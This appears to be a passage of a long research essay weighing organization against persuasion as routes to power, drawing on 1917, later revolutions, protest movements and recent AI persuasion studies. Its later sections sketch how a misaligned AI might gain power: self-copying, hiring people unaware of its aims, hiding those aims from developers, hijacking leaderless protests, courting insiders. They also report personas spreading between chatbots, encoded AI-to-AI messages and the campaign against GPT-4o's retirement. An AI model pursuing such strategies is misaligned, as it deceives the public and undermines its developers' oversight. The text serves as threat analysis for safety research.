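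Ulam's comparison with the other parties weakens any claim that openness wins revolutions. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that a party gains from having local leaders who know the public mood and can refuse a bad order. The Socialist Revolutionaries had plenty of open debate, but their leaders kept supporting the government whatever their branches wanted. The Bolshevik leaders in Petrograd changed their plans when workers and soldiers would not follow.

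The two men disagree less about Lenin than their argument suggests. In the preface to a book from the University of Pittsburgh Press (2026), Rabinowitch stresses how much individuals can matter, naming Lenin and Trotsky. Lenin could rarely just give orders, even though the Bolsheviks are famous for their discipline, and he spent much of 1917 trying to persuade his party. He won it over in April, failed to in July and September, and succeeded in October when he argued in person.

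### How far the case supports organization

Whether the Bolsheviks would have gained more from better organization or better persuasion depends on the month. Tighter control would have spared them the July Days, but it might have destroyed them in September. Better persuasion would have gained them little in the Petrograd factories, where most people already agreed with them. It might have won over millions of peasants in November, but only with far more speakers in the villages, and finding, sending and supervising speakers takes organization.

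A group with a message similar to the Bolsheviks' but weaker organization would be a better test than the Socialist Revolutionaries as a whole. The nearest examples are that party's left wing and the Menshevik-Internationalists, an antiwar group among the Mensheviks. Both wanted to replace Kerensky's coalition with a government of socialists and had some popular leaders, but neither had a proper party of its own in time. The Menshevik-Internationalists ran separately in only a few districts and got about 22,000 votes. This is evidence for organization over message, but it isn't decisive, because the two groups also differed from Lenin in not wanting to govern alone.

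1917 supports a limited version of the organization view. When a state is collapsing and millions of people already want roughly what a party offers, a party with people in the right committees and regiments can beat rivals with better speakers and more voters. It gives much less support to the idea that a few disciplined people can steer a population that does not care about their cause. The Bolsheviks had a third of a million members, most of whom had recently volunteered because of the slogans. In the critical weeks, those members and their neighbors limited what the leaders could do.

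An AI that hired people who did not know its purpose would not have volunteers like the Bolsheviks'. But it might have thousands of copies that followed one plan faithfully, which the Bolsheviks lacked. That would have been a great advantage in July 1917. In September, the copies would have needed to know when the plan was wrong. The people in Petrograd who knew this had learned it from workers and soldiers who were willing to tell them.

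## Does the pattern hold outside Russia?

People study the Bolsheviks because they won. If many other parties organized themselves the same way and lost, tight organization may have had little to do with the Bolsheviks' victory, and someone who knew only the Russian case couldn't tell.

Many parties did copy the Bolsheviks. In 1920 the Communist International set 21 conditions for joining, including strict centralization and discipline. Dozens of parties accepted, and many of them also got money and advisers from Moscow. Over the next twenty years, none of them took control of a country without the Red Army's help. Then, in the 1940s, communists in Yugoslavia, Albania, China and northern Vietnam came to power largely through their own efforts. Foreign armies had recently occupied all or part of each country. The parties had probably changed less than the states they were fighting, so the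 war seems to explain more of the difference than organization does.

The parties that won power also wrote the histories. A ruling party has archives, publishing houses and a good reason to credit its rise to wise leadership, while a party that the police break up in a few weeks leaves mostly court files and records of exiles' quarrels.

### Two victories and three defeats

The Chinese Communist Party came close to destruction twice. In 1927 its Nationalist allies turned on it and killed thousands of its members. In 1934 the Nationalists forced its main army into the Long March, a retreat that perhaps one in ten of those who set out completed. The party kept firm control of its remaining soldiers. During the war with Japan it sent organizers into villages behind Japanese lines, where they cut rents, collected taxes and found recruits, and it grew from about 40,000 members in 1937 to over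 a million in 1945. But the Japanese invasion had opened those villages to the party and wrecked many of the Nationalists' best divisions. After 1945 inflation eroded the pay of Nationalist soldiers and officials, and Soviet forces in Manchuria let the communists take captured Japanese weapons. Good organization kept the party alive long enough to use these advantages, most of which it had done little to create.

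*Viet Cong* (Pike, 1966) makes the best-known case for organization in Vietnam. It is a study of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement that fought the government of South Vietnam. Douglas Pike, an official of the US Information Agency, saw organization as the essence of the movement. Associations for farmers, women and young people reached into the villages, and party members steered them from within, much as Selznick's combat party would have done. *Inside the Vietcong*, a review of the book, valued the roughly 800 captured documents behind it but argued that Pike tended to draw conclusions they could not support. Such documents probably make the organization look more effective than it was, since its instructions describe how it was supposed to work. Pike was also writing nine years before the war ended, when North Vietnam's regular army, rather than the Front, took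 Saigon with tanks. By then the Front had suffered terrible losses in the Tet Offensive of 1968, and US troops had gone home.

In Hungary the communists needed very little organization to gain power, but they did not build enough support to keep it. They took office in March 1919, four months after founding their party. The previous government had resigned rather than accept an Allied demand for territory, and the Social Democrats had offered to merge with the communists, whose leader, Béla Kun, was in prison. Kun's government kept the big estates as collective farms instead of dividing them among the peasants, and so lost much of its support in the countryside. Romanian troops brought it down after 133 days.

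Two years later Kun was in Germany as one of Moscow's envoys, urging the Communist Party there to attack. The party claimed more than 350,000 members, about as many as the Bolsheviks had in October 1917. In the March Action of 1921 it called a general strike and an armed uprising, but most workers ignored it and the police crushed the uprising within two weeks. About half the members left within months. Paul Levi, who had recently led the party, published a condemnation of the uprising, and the party expelled him, though the Bolsheviks had refused to expel Kamenev for much the same offense.

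The Indonesian Communist Party was far larger than either. By 1965 it claimed about three million members, with many millions more in its unions and its peasant and women's groups, but it had no army. After a group of officers killed six generals that autumn, the army blamed the party and destroyed it. Soldiers and civilian militias killed about half a million people, by the usual lower estimates. The party had worked in the open for years, so its members were easy to find.

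Armed force settled all five cases, and the communists had an army that could win in only two of them, China and Vietnam. But anyone can pick five cases to suit an argument, so a count of many wars would be more useful.

### Longer wars, but no more victories

Balcells and Kalyvas (2025), in *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, made such a count for 178 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2016. In 41 of them, the main rebel group professed some form of Marxism or revolutionary socialism at the start. Balcells and Kalyvas expected these groups to fight better than others because a party ran the army, typically with a political officer beside each military commander. The groups also governed the places they held, providing clinics, courts and literacy classes, and got recruits and information in return. Balcells and Kalyvas therefore expected them to win more often.

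They were right about the fighting. About 83% of the wars with Marxist rebels were guerrilla wars, against 45% of the others. At any given point, a war with Marxist rebels was about 43% less likely to end than another war, and it typically caused about three times as many battle deaths. The differences in duration and deaths both shrink after adjusting for region and other features of the country. The difference in deaths is no longer statistically significant after also adjusting for the war's length.

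They were wrong about winning. Outcomes were available for 157 of the wars.

| Outcome | Marxist rebels (40 wars) | Other rebels (117 wars) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels won | 25% | 24% |
| Draw | 25% | 25% |
| Government won | 50% | 51% |

*Revolutionary Rebels and the “Marxist Paradox”*, an earlier version, found that Marxist rebels lost more often than others, so the result has changed a little. The sample is also small, and a rough calculation from the table is consistent with anything from a disadvantage of 14 percentage points to an advantage of 17. The data rule out a Leninist organization nearly guaranteeing victory, but it might still help a fair amount.

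Balcells and Kalyvas suspect that Marxist rebels provoked stronger opposition than other rebels did. Landowners who expected to lose everything would accept higher taxes to pay for the army, and foreign governments sent help. In Malaya the authorities invested heavily in police and tax collection, and in Peru the state brought more services to districts that the Shining Path guerrillas held or contested. States that survived a war with Marxist rebels gained more administrative capacity than states that survived other rebels, though this comparison covers only about fifty wars. Marxist rebels also tended to face states that were already stronger, so they may have had a real advantage even though their record only equaled that of other rebels.

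Contests between rebels in the same country avoid that problem. In Yugoslavia and Greece during the Second World War, and later in Eritrea, a Marxist group competed with a non-Marxist one and came out ahead. Foreign help doesn't seem to explain this, since Britain at first supported both sides in Yugoslavia and in Greece. But the Greek communists later lost a civil war to a government backed by Britain and then the United States. These are only three cases, but they fit 1917, when the Bolsheviks beat rival parties as the state collapsed. Organization may help a group more against rival challengers than against a government.

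The test has two other weaknesses. It sorts rebels by belief rather than by how well they were organized, and some non-Marxists, such as Ahmad Shah Massoud in Afghanistan, studied the same methods and used them well. It also leaves out groups that never got as far as a civil war. Balcells and Kalyvas note that most Marxist groups that took up arms failed, so the success rate for all that tried must be well below 25%. They also cite a study of Latin American groups, which found that those that grew strong tended to have a political wing and supporters abroad. Because the study compares Marxists with other Marxists, it offers modest evidence that organization matters.

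### Crowds without an organization

Some recent movements have had the opposite problem. They could bring out enormous crowds but had hardly any organization. *Twitter and Tear Gas* (Tufekci, 2017) draws on years of watching such movements, including the 2013 protest in Istanbul's Gezi Park, where volunteers ran kitchens, a library and clinics without formal leaders.

Tufekci compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. With their help, people get very high before they have learned what to do in a storm. Organizers once needed perhaps six months to prepare a rally, and the dull work taught them to make decisions together. Now they can fill a square using a hashtag, without that practice. Tufekci calls the usual result "tactical freeze", in which a movement cannot get past the tactic that made it famous. The US civil rights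 movement, by contrast, went from a bus boycott to sit-ins, freedom rides and citywide campaigns in under ten years.

Working Library's *Tactical freeze* reports two more of Tufekci's points. A movement without leaders is hard to stop by removing or bribing individuals, but it has nobody who can negotiate. A large crowd also worries a government less than it used to, because it no longer proves that anyone could organize the next step. Tufekci still refuses to call these movements failures. The March on Washington in 1963 came after years of work, while Occupy more or less began with its occupation of a New York park, so the two events belong to different stages of a movement.

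The journalist Vincent Bevins is harsher. Radical Philosophy (2024) describes his book *If We Burn* as a case against horizontalism, the belief that a movement should have no hierarchy. In Green European Journal's *Mass Protests Without Revolutions* (2025), Bevins says he looked at 2010s protests that overthrew or badly shook a government, and compared the results with what the first organizers had wanted. Most of the people he interviewed said they got the opposite.

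In Cairo on 28 January 2011, protesters defeated the police, who threw off their uniforms and fled. For a short time the crowd could have seized part of the state, such as its communications. Instead it occupied Tahrir Square, because that had been the aim of so many earlier protests. Two weeks later the army took power from President Hosni Mubarak. The Muslim Brotherhood, the largest organized force in the square, won the election that followed, but the army overthrew it in 2013.

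In Brazil the takeover was subtler. A small anarchist group, the Free Fare Movement, had been protesting over bus fares for eight years when a police crackdown in June 2013 brought huge numbers of people out in sympathy. Many of the newcomers had no interest in free buses. Some young people from free-market think tanks saw that the meaning of the protests was not yet settled, and founded the Free Brazil Movement, with an almost identical acronym. The new group led protests for the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff, who lost office in 2016, and later campaigned for Jair Bolsonaro.

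Bevins's evidence also has a selection problem. He chose the protests for their size and effects, so he has no comparison group of equally large protests with strong organizations. Egypt fits his argument less neatly than Brazil, because the Muslim Brotherhood was very well organized and still lost to the military.

South Korea comes closer to the missing comparison. In Paul Krugman's interview *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), the political scientist describes how trade unions quickly called people to parliament when the president declared martial law one night in December 2024. By morning the unions could credibly threaten a general strike, and Chenoweth thinks this persuaded the generals and others around the president that the plan would not work. The members of parliament who voted that night to end martial law presumably deserve some credit too.

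### Why fewer campaigns succeed

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives success rates for a much larger set of movements, made up of campaigns to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. From the 1960s until about 2010, over 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and as many as 65% did in the 1990s. Since 2010, less than 34% of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded, compared with 8% of armed ones.

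Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Movements rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, which put more pressure on the authorities, and people gather through social media faster than anyone can organize them. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe has also risen, from about a third to more than half.

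Better repression is the main rival explanation. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence. A Peace Science Digest summary of an earlier article by Chenoweth reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal force, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings became rarer. A later article by Chenoweth describes a standard set of authoritarian methods that had spread over the previous 15 years. Governments also help each other. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, a report on a meeting of activists and scholars at Harvard, describes authoritarian states as well funded and coordinated, and democracy movements as isolated and short of money.

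Chenoweth accepts that governments may have become better at this, but gives less weight to the ideas that today's regimes are more firmly entrenched and that the United States has stopped promoting democracy. Sudan's government looked immovable until protesters brought it down in 2019, and the United States often supported dictators anyway. These are fair points, but repression and weak organization are hard to separate. Fear of being shot keeps people at home, which shrinks a campaign, and some of the violent fringe may be police agents.

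The fall may also be partly a selection effect. Campaigners launched 60 nonviolent campaigns in the 2000s and 96 in the 2010s. Suppose, hypothetically, that 27 of the first 60 succeeded, or 45%. Suppose also that the next 96 included 60 equally strong campaigns, of which 27 again succeeded, and 36 weak ones that could never have started without the internet, of which 5 succeeded. The overall rate would fall to 33%, even though strong campaigns succeeded as often as before. A falling average therefore doesn't prove that organized movements have become less likely to succeed.

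The underlying data have also become controversial. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) argued that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reanalyzed the book's evidence and found that it had misreported some results in ways that favored nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's page *Data Projects* lists a working paper from August in which the two defend the evidence as surprisingly strong. The dispute is about violent and nonviolent campaigns up to 2006, so it does not directly affect the decline since 2010. But the figures for the decline depend a lot on what counts as a campaign and as a success. Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab puts the share of mass democracy movements defeated since 2010 at about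 90%, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate near 34% unless the 90% figure covers a different set of movements.

Leaderless movements have also had victories lately. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how young protesters helped bring down governments in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. In Madagascar the army then took over. In Nepal violent crowds pushed aside a peaceful march and burned down the parliament, and activists then picked an interim leader on the chat service Discord. A party founded four years earlier won the March 2026 election there by a landslide. A crowd can remove a government without much organization, but somebody with candidates or soldiers usually takes power afterward.

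### What an AI could copy from a party

Being able to copy itself would give a misaligned AI some advantages that these parties and movements lacked. It could replace a lost copy in minutes, while the Chinese communists needed years to replace the organizers they lost in 1927. It could give every recruit a political officer, which Marxist armies did only for commanders. It could also pay everyone, while most revolutionary parties could pay only a small staff.

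An AI that offered good wages would attract opportunists, though. Balcells and Kalyvas argue that the Marxist cause helped to weed them out and motivated the first recruits to take enormous risks.

Guerrillas also depend on neighbors who hide them and tell the army nothing. Some of those neighbors are relatives, and many believe that the rebels are fighting for people like them. An AI has no relatives among them. People may become very fond of one, but they could hardly think of it as one of their own, or expect it to share their punishment if the plan failed. Its ability to copy itself probably makes this worse, because followers trust a leader who may go to prison with them in a way they can't trust a program with backups.

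A party can also hold positions openly. The Bolsheviks had seats in the soviets, and South Korean unions could threaten a strike because everyone knew whom they represented. An AI cannot stand for election or join a union, so it would need people to hold these positions for it, and they might decide to keep the power for themselves. But if an AI had no public members, the police would have no membership lists like those of the Indonesian communists.

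Lacking a public cause would also both help and hurt an AI. A cause attracts volunteers who act without waiting for instructions, as workers and soldiers did in Petrograd, but it also warns the people who stand to lose. An AI that hid its aims would avoid the opposition that Marxist rebels provoked, at least for a while. If people discovered those aims, it might face a much broader alliance, because a takeover would threaten landowners and peasants alike. The Chinese communists lost badly in 1927 and still won in 1949, but an AI might not get a second attempt if its developers found out what it was doing.

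An AI might do better to take up a cause that people already support. In Brazil, a small, well-organized group called the Free Brazil Movement took over protests it had not started, because nobody in the crowd could speak for the rest. An AI could offer a leaderless movement what it lacks, such as a list of demands, a schedule and replies to every message, and most protesters would never need to know where the help came from. But the Free Brazil Movement had people who could lead a march and later take office, and the eventual winner in Egypt had an army. An AI that steered a crowd into toppling a government would still need its own people ready to form a new one.

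## How far does AI persuasion carry into action?

An AI that wanted to steer a protest or win over a general would need people to act for it, and their agreement might not be enough. Researchers have measured fairly precisely how much current AI systems change people's opinions. Fewer experiments have tested whether people then act, and the results suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are partly separate skills.

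### Against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI, and they were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of human persuader moved opinions than the control chat did, and how far the AI was ahead of each.

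| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a model | 9.7 | 4.1 |

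The last row uses a slightly different comparison, which puts the debaters' gap before coaching at 6.0 pp. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their 1 percentage point gain in persuasiveness could easily be due to chance. Slowing the AI down made much more difference, and *Import AI* reported that it removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the slowed version took a minute and a half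 to send about 55 words.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when a claim was false.

More claims bring diminishing returns. In the data, persuasion rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 114 claims in total. At the AI's usual number of words per claim, a person would have to read more than 5,000 words in a quarter of an hour. This gives some support to the idea that persuasion has a low ceiling, though a future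 system might find something that works better than adding more claims.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that facts fully explain AI persuasion. The study tested seven AI models with 19,145 participants on two American policy questions. Telling the models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall, and it cut GPT-5's effect roughly in half, from 20 percentage points to 11. Suggesting something concrete to do after the chat was more closely linked to changed opinions than citing evidence. But a chatbot may make such suggestions mainly to people who already seem convinced.

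The same experiments compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. On college fees for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical chatbot wrote about 600 words and answered objections, so the format may explain as much of the difference as the persuader does. An earlier test in a similar setting, with an older model, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion, which suggests that AI persuasion is improving.

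The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. To hold on to supporters, an AI would have to keep talking to them. It would have the capacity to do so, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop listening.

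### From opinion to signature

Signing a petition is a small act that researchers can observe. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults for roughly seven-minute conversations about real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. Talking to the persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models and different techniques.

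How much a version of the AI changed people's opinions did not predict how many signatures it got. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion techniques in the second. These low correlations do not mean that people signed petitions they disagreed with. With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation.

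Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. The versions of the AI that people said they learned the most from also tended to change the most opinions, with a correlation of 0.87, but learning had no such link with signing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best techniques for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

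Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Much of the 19.7 pp increase in signing therefore came from mobilizing existing supporters, as the text message to the bus drivers did. Mobilization helps an AI only if it can find people who already share its goals, or can attach its plans to a cause people already support.

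Donating money is a slightly more demanding test. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. Much of the lead came from donors giving more, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

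*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found more mixed results. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison group read one-sided information cards, a stricter comparison than an unrelated chat. On public policy, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but had no significant effect on whether they gave up part of a bonus of about $3. On investments, it persuaded more people to stake bonus money. Results in India differed from the other two countries on almost every measure, so British experiments may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond.

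In one condition, the DeepMind team told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and fear. In the policy conversations, the share of its messages containing such tactics rose from 9% to 30%, but the AI was not significantly more persuasive on any policy measure. Crude manipulation seems to add little to ordinary argument.

All these participants were paid to take part, which probably made them more patient with long messages from a stranger. Each had one or a few short conversations, in which nobody argued the other side. They were asked to give an email address, a few minutes or a few pounds at most, while a technician who connects a rack of servers for a misaligned AI risks much more.

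### One million people

A rough calculation shows how many recruits these effects might produce. Suppose an AI writes to one million people and 5% of them talk with it. If those 50,000 conversations work as well as the ones in the second petition study, they raise the share of people who sign a petition by 19.7 percentage points, which is 9,850 more people. If 1% of those people then take a risky step, such as quitting a job or hiding equipment in a garage, the AI has about 99 recruits. The 5% and the 1% are guesses.

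Doubling any of the three rates would double the total, but some have more room to grow than others. With the other two rates unchanged, the total would rise about fivefold, to 500, if everyone who talked to the AI signed because of it. It would reach 1,970 if all one million people talked to the AI, and 9,850 if every new signer took the costly step. The petition experiments measured only the signing rate, which has the least room to grow. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues themselves suspect that the main difficulty is getting people to engage at all.

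People could run the same campaign without an AI. Fifty thousand seven-minute conversations take about 5,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly three people, not counting time spent on the 950,000 who never reply. If human canvassers are a third as effective as the AI, as in the donation experiment, nine people could get the same result. Charities constantly run campaigns like this and get signatures and donations from them.

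Ninety-nine recruits would not be a source of power until they were organized. If they were scattered at random across Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies, only about seven would have two or more of them. In the union branch described earlier, 35 disciplined members could carry every motion, so 99 people might control two such branches. But they would first have to take jobs that made them eligible to join, turn up on the same evenings and vote the same way.

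The recruits would also have to stay committed. If their commitment faded as fast as opinions did in the follow-up survey, about 14 of them would be left after ten months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because someone who has quit a job for a cause has a reason to keep believing in it.

A supporter of the persuasion view would say that the AI should choose its targets, because one recruit in the right job could be worth more than the other 98 together. If 100 of the million people have access to something the AI badly needs, writing to the million at random would have about a 1% chance of recruiting even one of those 100, at the rates above. The AI would have to concentrate on them and work on each for months, as the trusted adviser did with the politician. No experiment has tested whether this would work, and it's hard to see how an ethical one could.

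### Without paid participants

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate opinions without being paid to take part. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, reports that the accounts adopted false identities and that the researchers profiled users without their consent. The experiment was over by the time moderators and users objected. So an AI can argue with the public for months without anyone stopping it, at least in a forum whose users want an argument. However, users there can change their minds without having to do anything afterward.

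In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude across 1.5 million conversations. In about one conversation in 2,000, the user seemed to have acted on a false belief that Claude had endorsed. In about one in 5,600, the user regretted sending a message Claude had written. Some users asked Claude, over 50 or more exchanges, exactly what to write in their romantic messages and when to send them. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

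Most of these people asked the AI to decide and do not seem to have been targets of a deliberate campaign. Users in general also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. This fits the view that an AI could gain influence mainly because people hand it over. The rates are low, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week.

### The spiral personas

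Some users have done much more for an AI than sign a petition. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of online accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many belonged to people who believed they had awakened a personality in their chatbot. Most cases began with GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and they became common around April 2025. Lopez calls the personalities Spiral Personas because they wrote a lot about spirals.

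A typical user first posted a long manifesto that the AI had written about its own awakening, then began a project with the AI. Many users spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved descriptions of a persona so that it could continue on another company's model, and others founded forums or campaigned for AI rights. A few carried messages between two AIs, in one case using an encoding that the users probably could not read.

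These people did months of unpaid work for an AI, far more than anyone has done in a laboratory experiment. But Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and did not estimate what share of users they were, so the earlier calculation still lacks a rate. The strongest predictors were heavy drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. An AI looking for engineers or officials would find few this way, although Lopez found some successful software developers. Some personas wrote plans for replacing civilization, but Lopez thought the plans were very silly.

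Lopez compares the personas to parasites because many of them reinforced false beliefs in users, who then helped the personas spread. One reader objected that this leaves out what the users were thinking. If they believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble, the reader argued, their behavior was misguided altruism and easy enough to understand. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of it, but thought the AI had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. The reader's explanation may be more worrying where takeover is concerned, because altruists can keep helping without further encouragement.

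### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% they said they depended on it for work or other practical purposes. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many people felt this way. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again within days.

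This is the closest real case to the likable AI that a reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined. The protesters got what they wanted, which is also what an AI trying to survive would have wanted.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on February 13. Its defenders had two weeks' notice and were better organized this time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users of one Reddit forum were planning street protests on particular dates, including at OpenAI's headquarters. The movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) presented the campaigners as a global coalition of users and developers, while Fortune (2026) described a small group begging Altman to keep the model. OpenAI retired it as planned.

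The looser campaign succeeded and the better organized one failed, which is some evidence against the organization view. But the campaigners' bargaining position had probably changed more than their methods. In August, OpenAI had upset many customers at once, without warning. By January, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and newer models offered some of its warmth.

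Lopez gives ChatGPT 190 million daily users in 2025, so even 0.1% may have been 190,000 people, slightly more than the Bolsheviks had as members in the summer of 1917. But the Bolsheviks had members in the soviets, the factories and the garrison. GPT-4o's defenders could post, march and cancel their subscriptions, and as far as anyone knows they had nobody inside OpenAI who could keep the model running.

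### Was anyone coordinating them?

In the GPT-4o campaigns, people did the visible coordinating through a forum, a hashtag and a press release. Users' months of attachment to the model are enough to explain the protest, though Lopez wonders whether the model's return in August was entirely luck. There is no published evidence that GPT-4o assigned anyone a role in the protest.

The spiral personas are harder to judge. They used the same symbols and made similar demands in accounts that seemed unconnected, which could suggest a common plan. Lopez considers whether the AIs were deliberately preparing the way for a more capable successor, but thinks the models most likely developed a self-spreading pattern of behavior by accident, with help from users who wanted to see it and enjoyed showing it to others. Unconnected conversations with the same model would also tend to produce similar texts.

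*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. We can ask the same about the idea of a coordinated campaign. If someone were directing the users, different people should have had different jobs. Some might have raised money while others got to know engineers, and duplicated work should have become rarer over time. Lopez instead describes many personas each writing its own manifesto and its own plan for a new civilization, while being polite about the others' work. Each AI gave its own user tasks, which is the first part of organization, but nobody seems to have combined the results.

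The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up work within days, so AI systems can now organize in a way the personas did not. But those agents directed one another and had no human followers, while GPT-4o, which did have devoted followers, apparently had no plan for them. Lopez points out that later models can learn from the August campaign that support from such followers works, whether or not GPT-4o meant to attract it.

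### What better persuasion has gained so far

In text conversations, AI already persuades strangers better than the best humans do, and the comparison of persuasion and organization as the main lever for gaining power starts from that level. Many companies and campaigns can buy access to the models that beat the debaters. If a modest lead in persuasion were enough to win great power, somebody would probably have used it that way by now, and there is little sign that anyone has.

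Supporters of the persuasion view can fairly answer that the lead is small and recent, and that they have a much larger one in mind. They can add that the AI in these experiments was a stranger. An AI that had managed someone's diary and finances for three years would start with trust that no debater had. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

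The evidence supports the organization view mainly by showing how willing people were to help an AI. Sympathizers signed when an AI asked them to, and some users took on long projects for one without pay. If people like these are fairly easy to find, an AI may have more trouble finding useful work for them than recruiting them. But none of the experiments varied how well participants were organized, so they cannot show that organizing them would have achieved more.

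On the third view, the retirement of GPT-4o is a reason not to read too much into users' devotion. OpenAI controlled the servers, so it could remove the model from ChatGPT over its followers' objections. Some users asked Claude to run their lives, which suggests that some people will hand over authority without much persuasion, but so far they have handed over only their own affairs. An AI would gain far more from a minister or chief executive who did the same, and the published experiments do not include anyone in such a position.

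## Can AI direct people today?

A few companies and researchers have begun to let AI systems organize real people. An AI manages a shop in San Francisco, another manages a café in Stockholm, and a website lets AI agents advertise odd jobs to anyone who signs up. None of these systems is known to have had hidden aims, and the shop has employed only a handful of people. Between them, the systems have had to hire, assign tasks, monitor, punish and coordinate, and some of these tasks have gone much better than others.

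### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave when running businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. To buy something, a customer picks up a telephone and talks to Luna.

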